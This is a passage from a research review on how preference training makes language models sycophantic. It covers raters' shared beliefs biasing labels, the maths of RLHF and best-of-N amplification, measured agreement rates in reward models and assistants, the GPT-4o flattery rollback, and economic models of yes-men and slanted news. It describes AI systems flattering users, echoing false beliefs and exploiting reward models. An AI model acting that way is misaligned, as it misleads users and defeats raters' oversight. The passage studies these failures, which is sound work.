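A Bayesian who consulted ten people with independent grounds for the same opinion would be right to add their log-odds. Training with β = 10 gives a single pooled opinion the weight of ten independent ones, so it counts the raters' shared prior ten times.

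### Weak pressure

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is approximately

β × s(1 − s) × reward gap

At β = 1, the approximation gives a rise of 8.2 percentage points in the example, close to the exact 8.8. Theorem 2 guarantees that if the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average over a set of prompts, agreement on those prompts will rise for every β up to some positive limit. For a single prompt, the condition is that the reward gap is positive. The theorem doesn't give the size of the limit or cover β above it.

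The last column of the table shows why that matters. The average reward gap across both kinds of prompt is about −0.3, so weak training reduces agreement, but by β = 10 agreement is well above where it started. Training can lower agreement by at most 30 points on the prompts where the reward favours correction, but can raise it by up to 70 on the others. If scores don't vary within groups, strong training moves overall agreement towards the share of prompts on which agreeing answers score higher, however small the margin. A negative average reward gap can therefore mislead a developer into expecting training to reduce agreement.

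### Best-of-N

Best-of-N leaves the policy as it is and selects among its answers. Let U(y) be the probability that a random answer from the starting policy scores no higher than y. If there are no ties, the first answer drawn beats the other N − 1 with probability U(y)^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so the probability that the returned answer agrees with the user is

N × average of A × U^(N−1)

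Some answer always wins, so N times the average of U^(N−1) alone is 1. Subtracting the starting rate of agreement then gives Theorem 3:

change in agreement = N × covariance of A and U^(N−1) under π₀

The scores affect this result only through their ranking. In the 30 per cent example, the answers within each group tie, which the theorem's proof excludes, but the result is easy to work out directly. Best-of-N returns a correction only if all N draws are corrections, so

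agreement = 1 − 0.7^N

Choosing the highest-reward answer from N samples gives 76 per cent agreement for N = 4 and 99.7 per cent for N = 16. These figures would be the same if the reward gap were 0.0001 instead of 0.39, whereas training with β = 10 on a gap that small would leave agreement at about 30 per cent.

Real answers also differ in clarity, detail and tone, which weakens the effect. Suppose scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the averages still differ by 0.39 points. A random agreeing answer then outscores a random correction only 61 per cent of the time, and selection acts mostly on qualities other than agreement.

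| N | Agreement, no variation within groups | Agreement, standard deviation of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 39% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 46% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 56% |

The normal distribution is a reasonable choice here. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that an open reward model's scores for a chat model's output were roughly normal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) concludes that optimising against a reward model behaves much like using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a normal distribution.

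If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, the effect of training is not weakened in the same way, because m₁/m₀ is still e^(0.39β) and β = 5 still gives 75 per cent agreement. But the policy has to change much more to reach that agreement. Its typical answer would score five standard deviations above its group's original average, a level that only about one in 3.5 million of the group's original answers reach.

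The two methods give similar results when they move the policy equally far. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 4.5 for N = 256. In this example, training reaches the same divergence at a β of about 3 and gives 58 per cent agreement, compared with 56 per cent for best-of-N.

### When amplification fails or reverses

A starting policy changes less if it already gives one answer with high probability. Shapira and colleagues note that if the policy is confident whatever the user believes, s(1 − s) is close to zero and the amplification almost disappears. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which an answer with a starting probability of exactly 0 or 1 keeps that probability whatever its reward.

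A policy's initial confidence protects it less against the bias as the optimisation pressure, β, increases. With a constant reward gap of 0.39 in favour of agreement, a policy that initially agrees 1 per cent of the time will agree 7 per cent of the time at β = 5 and 33 per cent at β = 10. If it initially agrees 0.1 per cent of the time, the figures are 0.7 and 5 per cent. Confidence can also preserve a mistake, since a policy that initially agrees 99.9 per cent of the time would still agree 87 per cent of the time at β = 5, even with a reward gap of −1, which favours correction.

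Amplification can reverse when the best corrections score far above everything else. The reward gap compares average scores, but the exponential weights depend increasingly on the highest scores as β grows. Shapira and colleagues show this with a counterexample in which a few corrections earn very high rewards. If, for illustration, every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 per cent of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1 per cent score 3, the reward gap is 0.97 in favour of agreement. As β increases, agreement rises from 30 to about 51 per cent, falls back to 30 per cent near β = 2.25, and reaches 0.2 per cent at β = 5.

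Best-of-N sampling reverses the bias only if it draws one of the rare corrections, which make up 0.7 per cent of the starting policy's answers. Agreement is 89 per cent at N = 16, 50 per cent at N = 100 and 3 per cent at N = 500. A developer who tried only small values of N would see the bias grow but not reverse.

Small differences in spread can have the same effect. If scores are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for agreeing answers and 1.1 for corrections, the ratio of weights is

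m₁/m₀ = e^(0.39β − 0.105β²)

Agreement then peaks at 38 per cent and drops below its starting level once β exceeds about 3.7. Conversely, a few very persuasive versions of the myth could make agreement rise under strong pressure even though corrections score higher on average.

A very high score may also be a mistake. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) warn in *Best-of-Tails* that a larger N makes best-of-N depend more on extreme scores, where a reward model is most likely to overestimate quality. Strong optimisation might therefore select text that only resembles an outstanding correction.

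Kwa and colleagues study the effect of such errors by treating the reward as true value plus error. If the error is independent of the value and light-tailed (extreme errors are very rare), weakening the penalty can keep raising the value of the answers. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get a very high reward without being any better than the starting policy. The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, but this offers little reassurance about label bias, because the error there depends on the value. On a prompt that states a popular misconception, the raters' prior raises the scores of the less accurate answers. Kwa and colleagues also say that independence seems to fail in practice.

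### Exact optimisation and unlimited data

Shapira and colleagues assume that training finds the best possible policy and that the reward model has learned from unlimited data. Real training often fails to find the best policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods on summarisation and safety tasks and found that best-of-N came close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well below it.

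If developers stop training early, agreement might not get near the 95 per cent that the formula predicts at the end of training for β = 10. Training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to produce. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves this for a standard family of training methods. In the 30 per cent example, the standard deviation of the scores is only 0.18 points.

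Limited data causes a different problem, *over-optimisation*, in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors until its answers get worse. To measure this cheaply, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised a policy against a smaller model, the policy's score from the gold model rose and then fell. More training data generally led to better gold scores.

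Aouad and colleagues studied how much data is needed, using up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. When data is the limiting factor, 500 times as many comparisons would therefore increase the improvement by only about 40 per cent. Allowing a larger divergence without more data risks over-optimisation.

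These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the labels. Gao and colleagues point out that the labels can also depart from what people want, for example when labellers choose an answer that only appears to meet their aims, and that their experiments don't capture this. Label bias from a shared prior is one way labels depart from what people want. Collecting more comparisons would not remove this bias, but it would let developers optimise the policy further before over-optimisation sets in, which could make the policy more sycophantic.

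Combining several reward models has a similar limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging the models' scores reduces the harm from errors, but the proof assumes that the errors cancel out on average. They leave systematic bias to future work.

Asking the same raters to check the trained policy wouldn't reveal the problem either. In the 30 per cent example with β = 10, raters who match probabilities would prefer the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's 56 per cent of the time. The developer would see a modest improvement, even though the policy's agreement with the false belief had more than tripled.

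## What has been measured in preference data, reward models and trained assistants?

In theory, raters' beliefs skew their labels, the labels skew the reward, and optimisation then makes the policy agree with users more often. Researchers have measured the labels, rewards and policies but have not recorded what the raters believed, so the evidence that beliefs affect labels is indirect.

### What raters' choices favour

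Sharma and colleagues produced the best-known early evidence. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression to predict the workers' choices:

log-odds of preferring answer A = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

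Each φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if the other answer does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight in the regression. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer was preferred, though authoritativeness was sometimes a stronger one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. But with the other features equal, no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50 to 56 per cent. If raters matched probabilities and found both answers equally convincing, a prior of only 0.56 for the user's view would produce an effect of that size.

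The regression used the beliefs that users stated or implied, but no data on what the raters themselves believed. The same workers wrote the messages and chose between the replies in this dataset, so the users' and raters' beliefs often matched. A worker who preferred the agreeing answer may have thought it was true, enjoyed it, or been playing the part of a satisfied user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similarly modest preference for agreeable answers in three datasets. The two answers were equally agreeable in most comparisons in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Much of the preference was also for agreement with claims that deserved it. On valid factual claims, for example, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14 or 15 percentage points in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena and by 4 in Community Alignment.

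Higher stakes should raise a careful rater's criterion for endorsing a claim, but they had no consistent effect on the advantage of agreeable answers. In hh-rlhf it shrank from 12.5 points when little was at stake to 2.9 when a lot was, while in Chatbot Arena it grew from 7.8 to 16.3.

Sharma and colleagues' test with 266 misconceptions comes closer to measuring the effect of a prior, because the workers had not written the prompts. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability that the AI model Claude 2 assigned to each one. The workers' preference for the truth was weaker at the harder levels, as one would expect if they also found those misconceptions more plausible. But Claude 2's probabilities are a poor substitute for the workers' own beliefs, and the false answers at the harder levels may also have been more persuasive.

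### What reward models favour

The same researchers tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. This preference model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. It scored a persuasive false answer above a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", for 95 per cent of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45 per cent of the time. A correction without reasons gives a reader little evidence, so the 95 per cent result may show a preference for informative answers more than a preference for agreement.

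Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap directly. They took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken view, either as a tentative guess or as a challenge to an answer the assistant had already given. The muscle-to-fat question is one of their prompts. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three public reward models. The models had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons.

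Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on the remaining prompts, so these reward models usually discouraged sycophancy.

Style may account for some of the positive gaps. To get agreeing answers, the researchers told a model to support the user's stance and never suggest that the stance could be wrong. To get corrections, they told it to put accuracy first. The two sets of answers could therefore differ in warmth, confidence and length as well as in their conclusions, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Scoring corrections written in the same encouraging tone would show how much this matters. The prompts are also imperfect. One asks for the assistant's favourite colour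 and suggests blue, and agreeing with that is not false.

A positive gap would appear on a minority of prompts if raters shared only some of the misconceptions, or if the reward models made errors unrelated to anyone's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues did not check whether the gap was larger for more widespread misconceptions, which would help tell these explanations apart.

### What happens under optimisation

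Next they tested whether the sign of the gap predicts how optimisation changes agreement with the user. They divided the prompts by that sign and applied best-of-N to a different model's answers. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. Because the answers came from a different model, this is a fair test of whether the gap carries over to new answers. But the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, so the test doesn't show where the gap came from.

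In the same study, one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This extends the result to training, though only for that one model.

Sharma and colleagues' earlier results were more mixed. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- feedback sycophancy, or judging a text more favourably because the user likes it
- answer sycophancy, or changing a factual answer to fit the user's guess
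- mimicry, or repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath

Using the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. But feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same preference model. Mimicry may have changed in opposite directions because the two tests started from different models, or because the training also covered many other kinds of prompt.

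The theorems allow optimisation to either increase or reduce agreement, depending on which answers score highest. Sharma and colleagues' results are therefore consistent with the theory but support it only weakly, because nobody had measured the reward gap beforehand and used it to predict the direction of the change.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the same preference model with a short exchange added before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers. If it had only learned raters' mistaken beliefs about the facts, a request for the truth should have made little difference. Some of its reward for agreement probably had another cause, although the request may also have led it to rely more on knowledge from its original training.

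### Do models agree before anyone rates them?

Pretraining can make a language model agree with users without any influence from raters. The model learns to continue text, and in ordinary writing a stated opinion is often followed by text that shares it. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. They argue that the training would have removed it if the preference model had strongly discouraged it. On this view, the reward may have failed to remove sycophancy that was already there.

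In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed 13 versions of open models through successive stages of training. Using multiple-choice questions, they measured two quantities in log-odds. The *gap* is how strongly the model prefers its own answer to another option, and the *push* is how far a user's suggestion reduces that lead. If the gap is 2 and the push is 1.5, the model keeps its answer. Bayes' rule adds log-odds in the same way, with the prior in place of the gap and the evidence in place of the push.

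Every base model tested (a model not yet trained as an assistant) shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt. Base models also gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. Much of the shift came from merely mentioning an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement of B.

When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every model with assistant training gave them up more often. This was already true after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which models imitate example answers, and before any preference training, so human preferences between answers can't be the only cause. Preference training then reduced the problem in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

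In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 model versions from 30 lineages, each the series of versions leading to one released model, and reached a partly different conclusion. They wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. In most lineages, models abandoned the verdict more often after disagreement than after a neutral remark, even before assistant training. Later training changed this difference in the probability of abandonment by a median of 0.11, increasing it in some lineages and reducing it in others.

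The two studies used different questions, and Yao and colleagues had models defend their own answers rather than a verdict written for them. The boundary between training stages has also blurred, because developers may add data containing instructions, which exposes a base model to something like an assistant's behaviour. In Huang and Cai's study, the base model OLMo 3 7B became much more yielding within 2,000 training steps after its developers added such data, and the effect of disagreement rose from 0.24 to 0.59.

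Huang and Cai also looked at which questions each model gave way on, comparing six released models with their earlier versions. The version taken just after preference training predicted most of the pattern in the final model, while the base model predicted very little. Preference training might therefore have a small effect on how much a model yields overall but a large effect on which claims it yields to. Raters' beliefs could influence that pattern, but nobody has compared the two.

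### Courtesy and user approval

Training can also teach agreement when no human rater is involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge reward answers for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. An AI model wrote the judge's instructions, which for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on these scores and compared it with one trained to show the opposite quality.

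They did this for 20 qualities, chosen because each seemed likely to reward sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent for the models trained to show the opposites. The difference grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to nearly 3. For 20 qualities chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. So a judge's preference for courtesy can produce the kind of amplification that the theory predicts, even if the judge has no mistaken beliefs about the facts.

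The most public case of sycophancy involved feedback from users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

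OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward is 0.5 points higher for correction than for agreement, while user ratings are 1 point higher for agreement. With weights of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, the combined reward is 0.2 points higher for correction, so training reduces agreement. A moderate change in the weights, to 0.6 and 0.4, makes the combined reward 0.1 points higher for agreement, so training increases agreement instead.

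Users who rate replies to their own messages should show the strongest preference for answers that fit their beliefs, but they also have the most reason to enjoy praise. Much of what went wrong with OpenAI's update concerned emotions and plans, where there was often no fact to be mistaken about. The episode is therefore better evidence that approval affects ratings than that raters' beliefs do. It also shows the weakness of testing a model on users when the bias came from users' ratings. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

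### Telling sycophancy from learning

An assistant that changes its answer after hearing the user's opinion may be reasoning well, because the user might know something, or it may just be deferring to the user. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates these two possibilities by varying who holds the opinion. Models estimated the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end, in three versions of the same prompt. In one version nobody gave an opinion, in another a named third person expected the outcome, and in the third the user expected it.

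If the user and the third person are equally well informed, their opinions deserve the same weight. Atwell and colleagues therefore count only the additional change in the third version as sycophancy. They measure it in log-odds, the unit used in the results below.

| Model | Effect of a third person's opinion | Extra effect if the opinion is the user's | Where the extra effect would move a 50% estimate |
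|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Most of GPT-4o mini's change would have happened no matter who held the opinion. The usual test would still rank it as more sycophantic than Phi-4, because that test only compares the user's opinion with no opinion at all. Comparing the user's opinion with a third person's could also misjudge a model in either direction, because a user may know more about their own negotiation than a stranger does, and mentioning only one third person's view may hint that the user shares it.

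Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models' estimates were consistent with Bayes' rule. They asked each model for its prior and for the probability of some evidence if the outcome did or did not occur, then calculated what it should conclude. Hearing the user's opinion generally increased the error of models that had already moved too far toward that opinion and, by luck, reduced the error of those that had not moved far enough. But the calculated answer leaves out the user's opinion, so even reasonable learning from the user counts as a mistake, and the comparison with a third person is the fairer test.

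### How sycophantic are current models?

Measurements from late 2026 still find a good deal of sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) reports tests of eight recent models in conversations of several turns. Failure rates ranged from 26 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed about half the time or more. Telling the models to prioritise accuracy cut the rate from 27 to 3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and from 64 to 7 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also made all eight models more prone to the opposite failure of being cold or paternalistic.

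Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 somewhat older models on a different set of prompts and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2 to 48 per cent. The average was 34 per cent when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent when they seemed open to it. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate by 7 points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o mini. A rater's prior about the facts would not explain why the rate depends on the user's attitude and identity.

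The effects can be smaller on plain factual questions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, put 12,165 yes-or-no questions to Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao. When the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by at most 5.2 percentage points, but many more individual answers changed. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek switched to the user's wrong answer on about 12 per cent of the questions it had got right, and to "uncertain" on another 18 per cent. Many other answers must have become correct to offset these losses, and some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

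Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. It made all three models less likely to switch from a correct answer to an uncertain one, but more likely to switch from an uncertain answer to agreeing with the user's mistake. Telling the models to judge independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but did not improve the other two models.

A model can score low on all these tests even if label bias from raters' shared beliefs had a large effect on it. If raters taught a model that muscle turns into fat, it might say so to everyone, including users who express no view. Liu and colleagues, like Atwell and colleagues, measure how a stated opinion changes a model's answers, so they would count this model as mistaken but not as sycophantic.

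### The missing measurement

Only the link between a rater's own prior and their label lacks direct evidence. A cheap first check would be to survey the public on the misconceptions that Shapira and colleagues used and see whether the reward gap is larger for the more widely believed ones. A clear relationship would support the Bayesian account, though it could also arise because popular misconceptions come with better arguments.

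A direct test would ask raters how probable they consider a range of claims, then have them compare answers about those claims several weeks later, when they are less likely to remember the first question. The researchers would match the answers for length and tone, and decide at random whether the user in the prompt believes or doubts the claim. The table shows the expected choices of raters who match probabilities, if the two answers are equally convincing. The courtesy column is for raters who care only about siding with the user, and it uses an invented figure of 60 per cent for how often they do so.

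| Rater's prior for the myth | User's view of the myth | Chooses the myth, if only the prior matters | Chooses the myth, if only courtesy matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Believes it | 80% | 60% |
| 0.8 | Doubts it | 80% | 40% |
| 0.2 | Believes it | 20% | 60% |
| 0.2 | Doubts it | 20% | 40% |

Real raters would probably show some of both. A regression could estimate the two effects together:

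log-odds of choosing the myth = a × logit(p) + b × s + L

Here p is the rater's prior, s is 1 if the user believes the myth and −1 if the user doubts it, and L is the strength of the evidence in the answers. Researchers could estimate L from raters with a prior near one half. For matching raters with no interest in courtesy, a is 1 and b is 0. A third version of the prompt could attribute the opinion to someone other than the user, as in Atwell and colleagues' design. This would show whether b reflects courtesy or learning from what others think.

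A positive *a* could still arise because raters enjoy answers that agree with them. Paying some raters for correct choices should weaken that motive without affecting honest inference. People who hold a belief may also differ from those who don't in education or carefulness, so part of the experiment should use invented topics and randomly assign raters' beliefs about them, as Koehler did with scientists.

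Researchers could then use the same labels to test the later stages, reward modelling and policy training. They would train one reward model on the choices of raters who believed a set of myths and another on the choices of raters who doubted them, using the same pairs of answers for both. They would measure each model's reward gap on new prompts, including some in which the user expresses no opinion, and optimise a copy of the same policy against each model. If shared priors work as the theory predicts, the believers' reward model should favour the myths more strongly than the doubters', and the policy trained on it should repeat them more often, even when the user has expressed no opinion.

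## Is agreement still evidence once the answerer has learned what the judge believes?

If raters' labels have taught an assistant that muscle turns into fat, a user who shares the belief will hear it confirmed. Agreement from an independent source would be a reason to become surer of the claim and to think better of the source. But this reasoning assumes that, once we know whether the claim is true, the judge's belief tells us nothing more about what the source will say:

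P(answer | truth, judge's belief) = P(answer | truth)

A stranger giving directions meets this condition because they don't know which street the visitor already knows. An assistant can break it by fitting its answer to a belief stated in the prompt. It can also break it by learning a popular belief in training and repeating it to everyone, including users who hold that belief but never mention it.

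### How much is agreement worth?

Suppose a source repeats the judge's belief with probability c, and otherwise gives its own view, which is right with probability q. It agrees with a true belief with probability c + (1 − c)q and with a false one with probability c + (1 − c)(1 − q), so

likelihood ratio of agreement = [c + (1 − c)q] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)]

If the source always agrees, c and the ratio are both 1, so under Bayes' rule the judge's belief doesn't change. The judge also learns nothing about the source's competence, because a competent source and an incompetent one would both have agreed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless once they saw that it would validate any position.

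The table shows what should happen to a judge with a prior of 0.7 when q is 0.8.

| Probability of echoing, c | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement | How often the source disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | – | never |

If the source echoes the judge more often, its disagreement becomes rarer but is no weaker as evidence, because the source disagrees only when it gives its own view. A judge who wrongly assumes that the source never echoes (c = 0) will become 0.90 confident every time the source agrees.

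### Workers who report what the manager thinks

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) examines why a source might start echoing the judge. In its model, a firm pays workers according to a manager's subjective evaluation. The manager needs to know some number and has a rough estimate of it, and a worker can get a better estimate by putting in effort. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the manager can judge the worker only by how close the report comes to the manager's own estimate. Paying for closeness encourages effort, since careful estimates tend to be closer, but it also encourages the worker to find out what the manager thinks.

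Suppose the worker's measurement is 100, with a typical error of 10, and the manager's estimate has a typical error of 20. A worker who knows nothing about the manager's estimate should expect it to be near 100, so the worker earns the most by reporting honestly. If the worker discovers that the manager's estimate is 120, the most accurate combination of the two figures is 104, but the worker earns the most by reporting 120, from which the manager learns nothing about the measurement.

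Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without incentive pay, giving up some effort to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. *Why Yes Men*, a blog post on Overcoming Bias, objects that a manager in this position ought to hide their opinion until the last possible moment, yet real managers with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that they may want to show dominance, or that their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

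### Newspapers that slant towards their readers

In Prendergast's model, the worker needs to know the manager's opinion. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, the working paper behind their 2006 article, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) model readers who want only the truth. They show that a news firm can still slant its reports to fit these readers' views when it knows only what they generally believe.

A story has two possible versions, and readers believe one of them is true with probability p, which is above one half. High-quality firms always learn the truth and report it. Ordinary firms receive a signal that is right with probability q, which is higher than p, and may report the opposite of what it indicates. Readers can't tell which kind of firm they are reading, but a firm earns more in future if they think it is probably high-quality.

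Readers who never learn the truth can judge a firm only by its reports. If ordinary firms were honest, agreement would improve a firm's reputation, just as it makes other sources look more competent, so ordinary firms would start to slant. They can't agree every time, however, because any firm that contradicted its readers would then have to be a high-quality one. The slanting settles at the point where both kinds of firm agree with readers equally often, which requires

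slant = (2p − 1)(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Here the slant is the probability that an ordinary firm with a signal against readers' belief reports in favour of it anyway.

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, a high-quality firm will support readers' belief in 700 of 1,000 stories. An ordinary firm receives 620 supporting signals, of which 560 are right and 60 wrong, and 380 contrary ones. To match the 700, it has to misreport 80 of the contrary signals, a slant of about 21 per cent. It is then right on 84 per cent of the stories where readers' belief is true and 63 per cent of those where that belief is false. If it reported honestly, it would be right on 80 per cent of each.

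In this equilibrium, agreement is no longer evidence of a firm's quality. It is still some evidence about the story, but an ordinary firm's agreement now has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 instead of 4. The slant increases with the strength of readers' priors, from 9 per cent when p is 0.6 to 29 per cent when p is 0.75, but it doesn't depend on how common high-quality firms are, as long as there are some. The formula describes the most informative outcome possible without verification. In the least informative outcome, ordinary firms ignore their signals and support readers' belief in 70 per cent of stories, chosen at random.

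### Why verification helps and everyone can lose

Now suppose that readers sometimes find out what really happened. A firm whose report turns out to be false can't be high-quality, so its reputation collapses. In the example, an ordinary firm that shares its readers' prior and receives a contrary signal should still think the signal is 63 per cent likely to be right, so if readers are sure to learn the truth, the firm does better to report the signal honestly.

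When readers only sometimes learn the truth, the firm weighs the two cases against each other. If high-quality firms are rare and future profits are proportional to reputation, the slant in the example falls from 21 to about 12 per cent when readers learn the truth a quarter of the time, and disappears when they learn it a little over half the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that newspapers' sports columnists don't excessively favour their local teams when forecasting games. The model predicts more slant on foreign wars and tax policy, where the outcome is hard to observe or arrives long after the report.

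Slanting can hurt firms as well as their readers. Readers expect it and discount the reports, so ordinary firms gain little reputation from it, and readers will pay less for less accurate news. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that when high-quality firms are rare enough, forcing firms to be honest would raise profits without hurting readers, as long as the slant doesn't vanish as those firms become rarer. An ordinary firm can't get the same result by promising honesty, because readers who believed the promise would reward it for agreeing with them, which would give it a reason to slant.

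Competition between news outlets can reduce slanting if rivals expose each other's mistakes. But Panova (2026), in *Media market structure and confirmatory news*, finds that it does so only when readers' priors are fairly strong, and that it can encourage slanting when they are weak. If two outlets disagree and the truth stays hidden, readers later buy only the one that confirmed their prior.

### One judge and two chatbots

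A preference rater is in much the same position as the judge in Hörner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), who chooses between two chatbots that are each rewarded for being chosen. One chatbot has the true answer, a number between −1 and 1, and the other has no information about it. The judge has a rough estimate of the number and can reject any answer too far from that estimate.

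In the best equilibrium for the judge, the informed chatbot tells the truth, and the uninformed one draws its guesses from the same distribution as true answers. If the judge's idea can be wrong by up to 0.5, the judge can reject the guess 58 per cent of the time and picks the informed chatbot 79 per cent of the time. When the judge can't reject either answer, both are equally likely to be true, even if one had seemed more plausible beforehand, because the uninformed chatbot's guesses are plausible as often as true answers are.

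Honesty here depends on the judge settling those ties in favour of the more extreme answer, the one that was less likely to look plausible in advance. If the judge tossed a coin instead, the uninformed chatbot would do better by giving safe answers near the middle. A rater who favoured the answer closer to their expectations would reward safe guesses even more. Hörner and Onuchic also find that when some true answers are more common than others, the uninformed chatbot avoids the most extreme answers even in the judge's best equilibrium.

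### What carries over to a trained model

Shapira and colleagues showed that optimisation against a reward that favours agreement is enough to slant a language model's answers. The model doesn't have to want to look competent or work out what anyone believes. The economic models' basic result requires only a source that does better by satisfying a judge who can't check the facts, and preference training can put a language model in that position. Verification should therefore help, since raters who can look up the answer have less reason to reward one that merely fits their prior.

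The limit on slanting does not carry over to a reward model with fixed scores. Gentzkow and Shapiro's firm stops at 21 per cent because readers anticipate the slant. If readers took every firm to be honest and never learned the truth, agreement would always improve a firm's reputation, and ordinary firms would agree every time. Such a reward model creates a similar incentive, since it rewards the thousandth agreeing answer as much as the first. The result about profits doesn't transfer directly either, because it depends on readers noticing the slant and paying less.

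Training could also weaken the evidence that raters use. A policy that has learned which details raters find convincing may put them in its false answers as well as its true ones. If developers collect new labels on those answers, raters will find it harder to tell the true ones from the false ones, and a rational rater will rely more on the prior.

### Bayesian users who trust the chatbot

Users of the finished assistant face the same problem as raters. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who updates by Bayes' rule but doesn't know how the chatbot chooses its evidence. The user states a hypothesis, choosing each one with the probability they assign to it. The chatbot replies with an example generated as if that hypothesis were true, and the user treats the example as a fair sample from the world.

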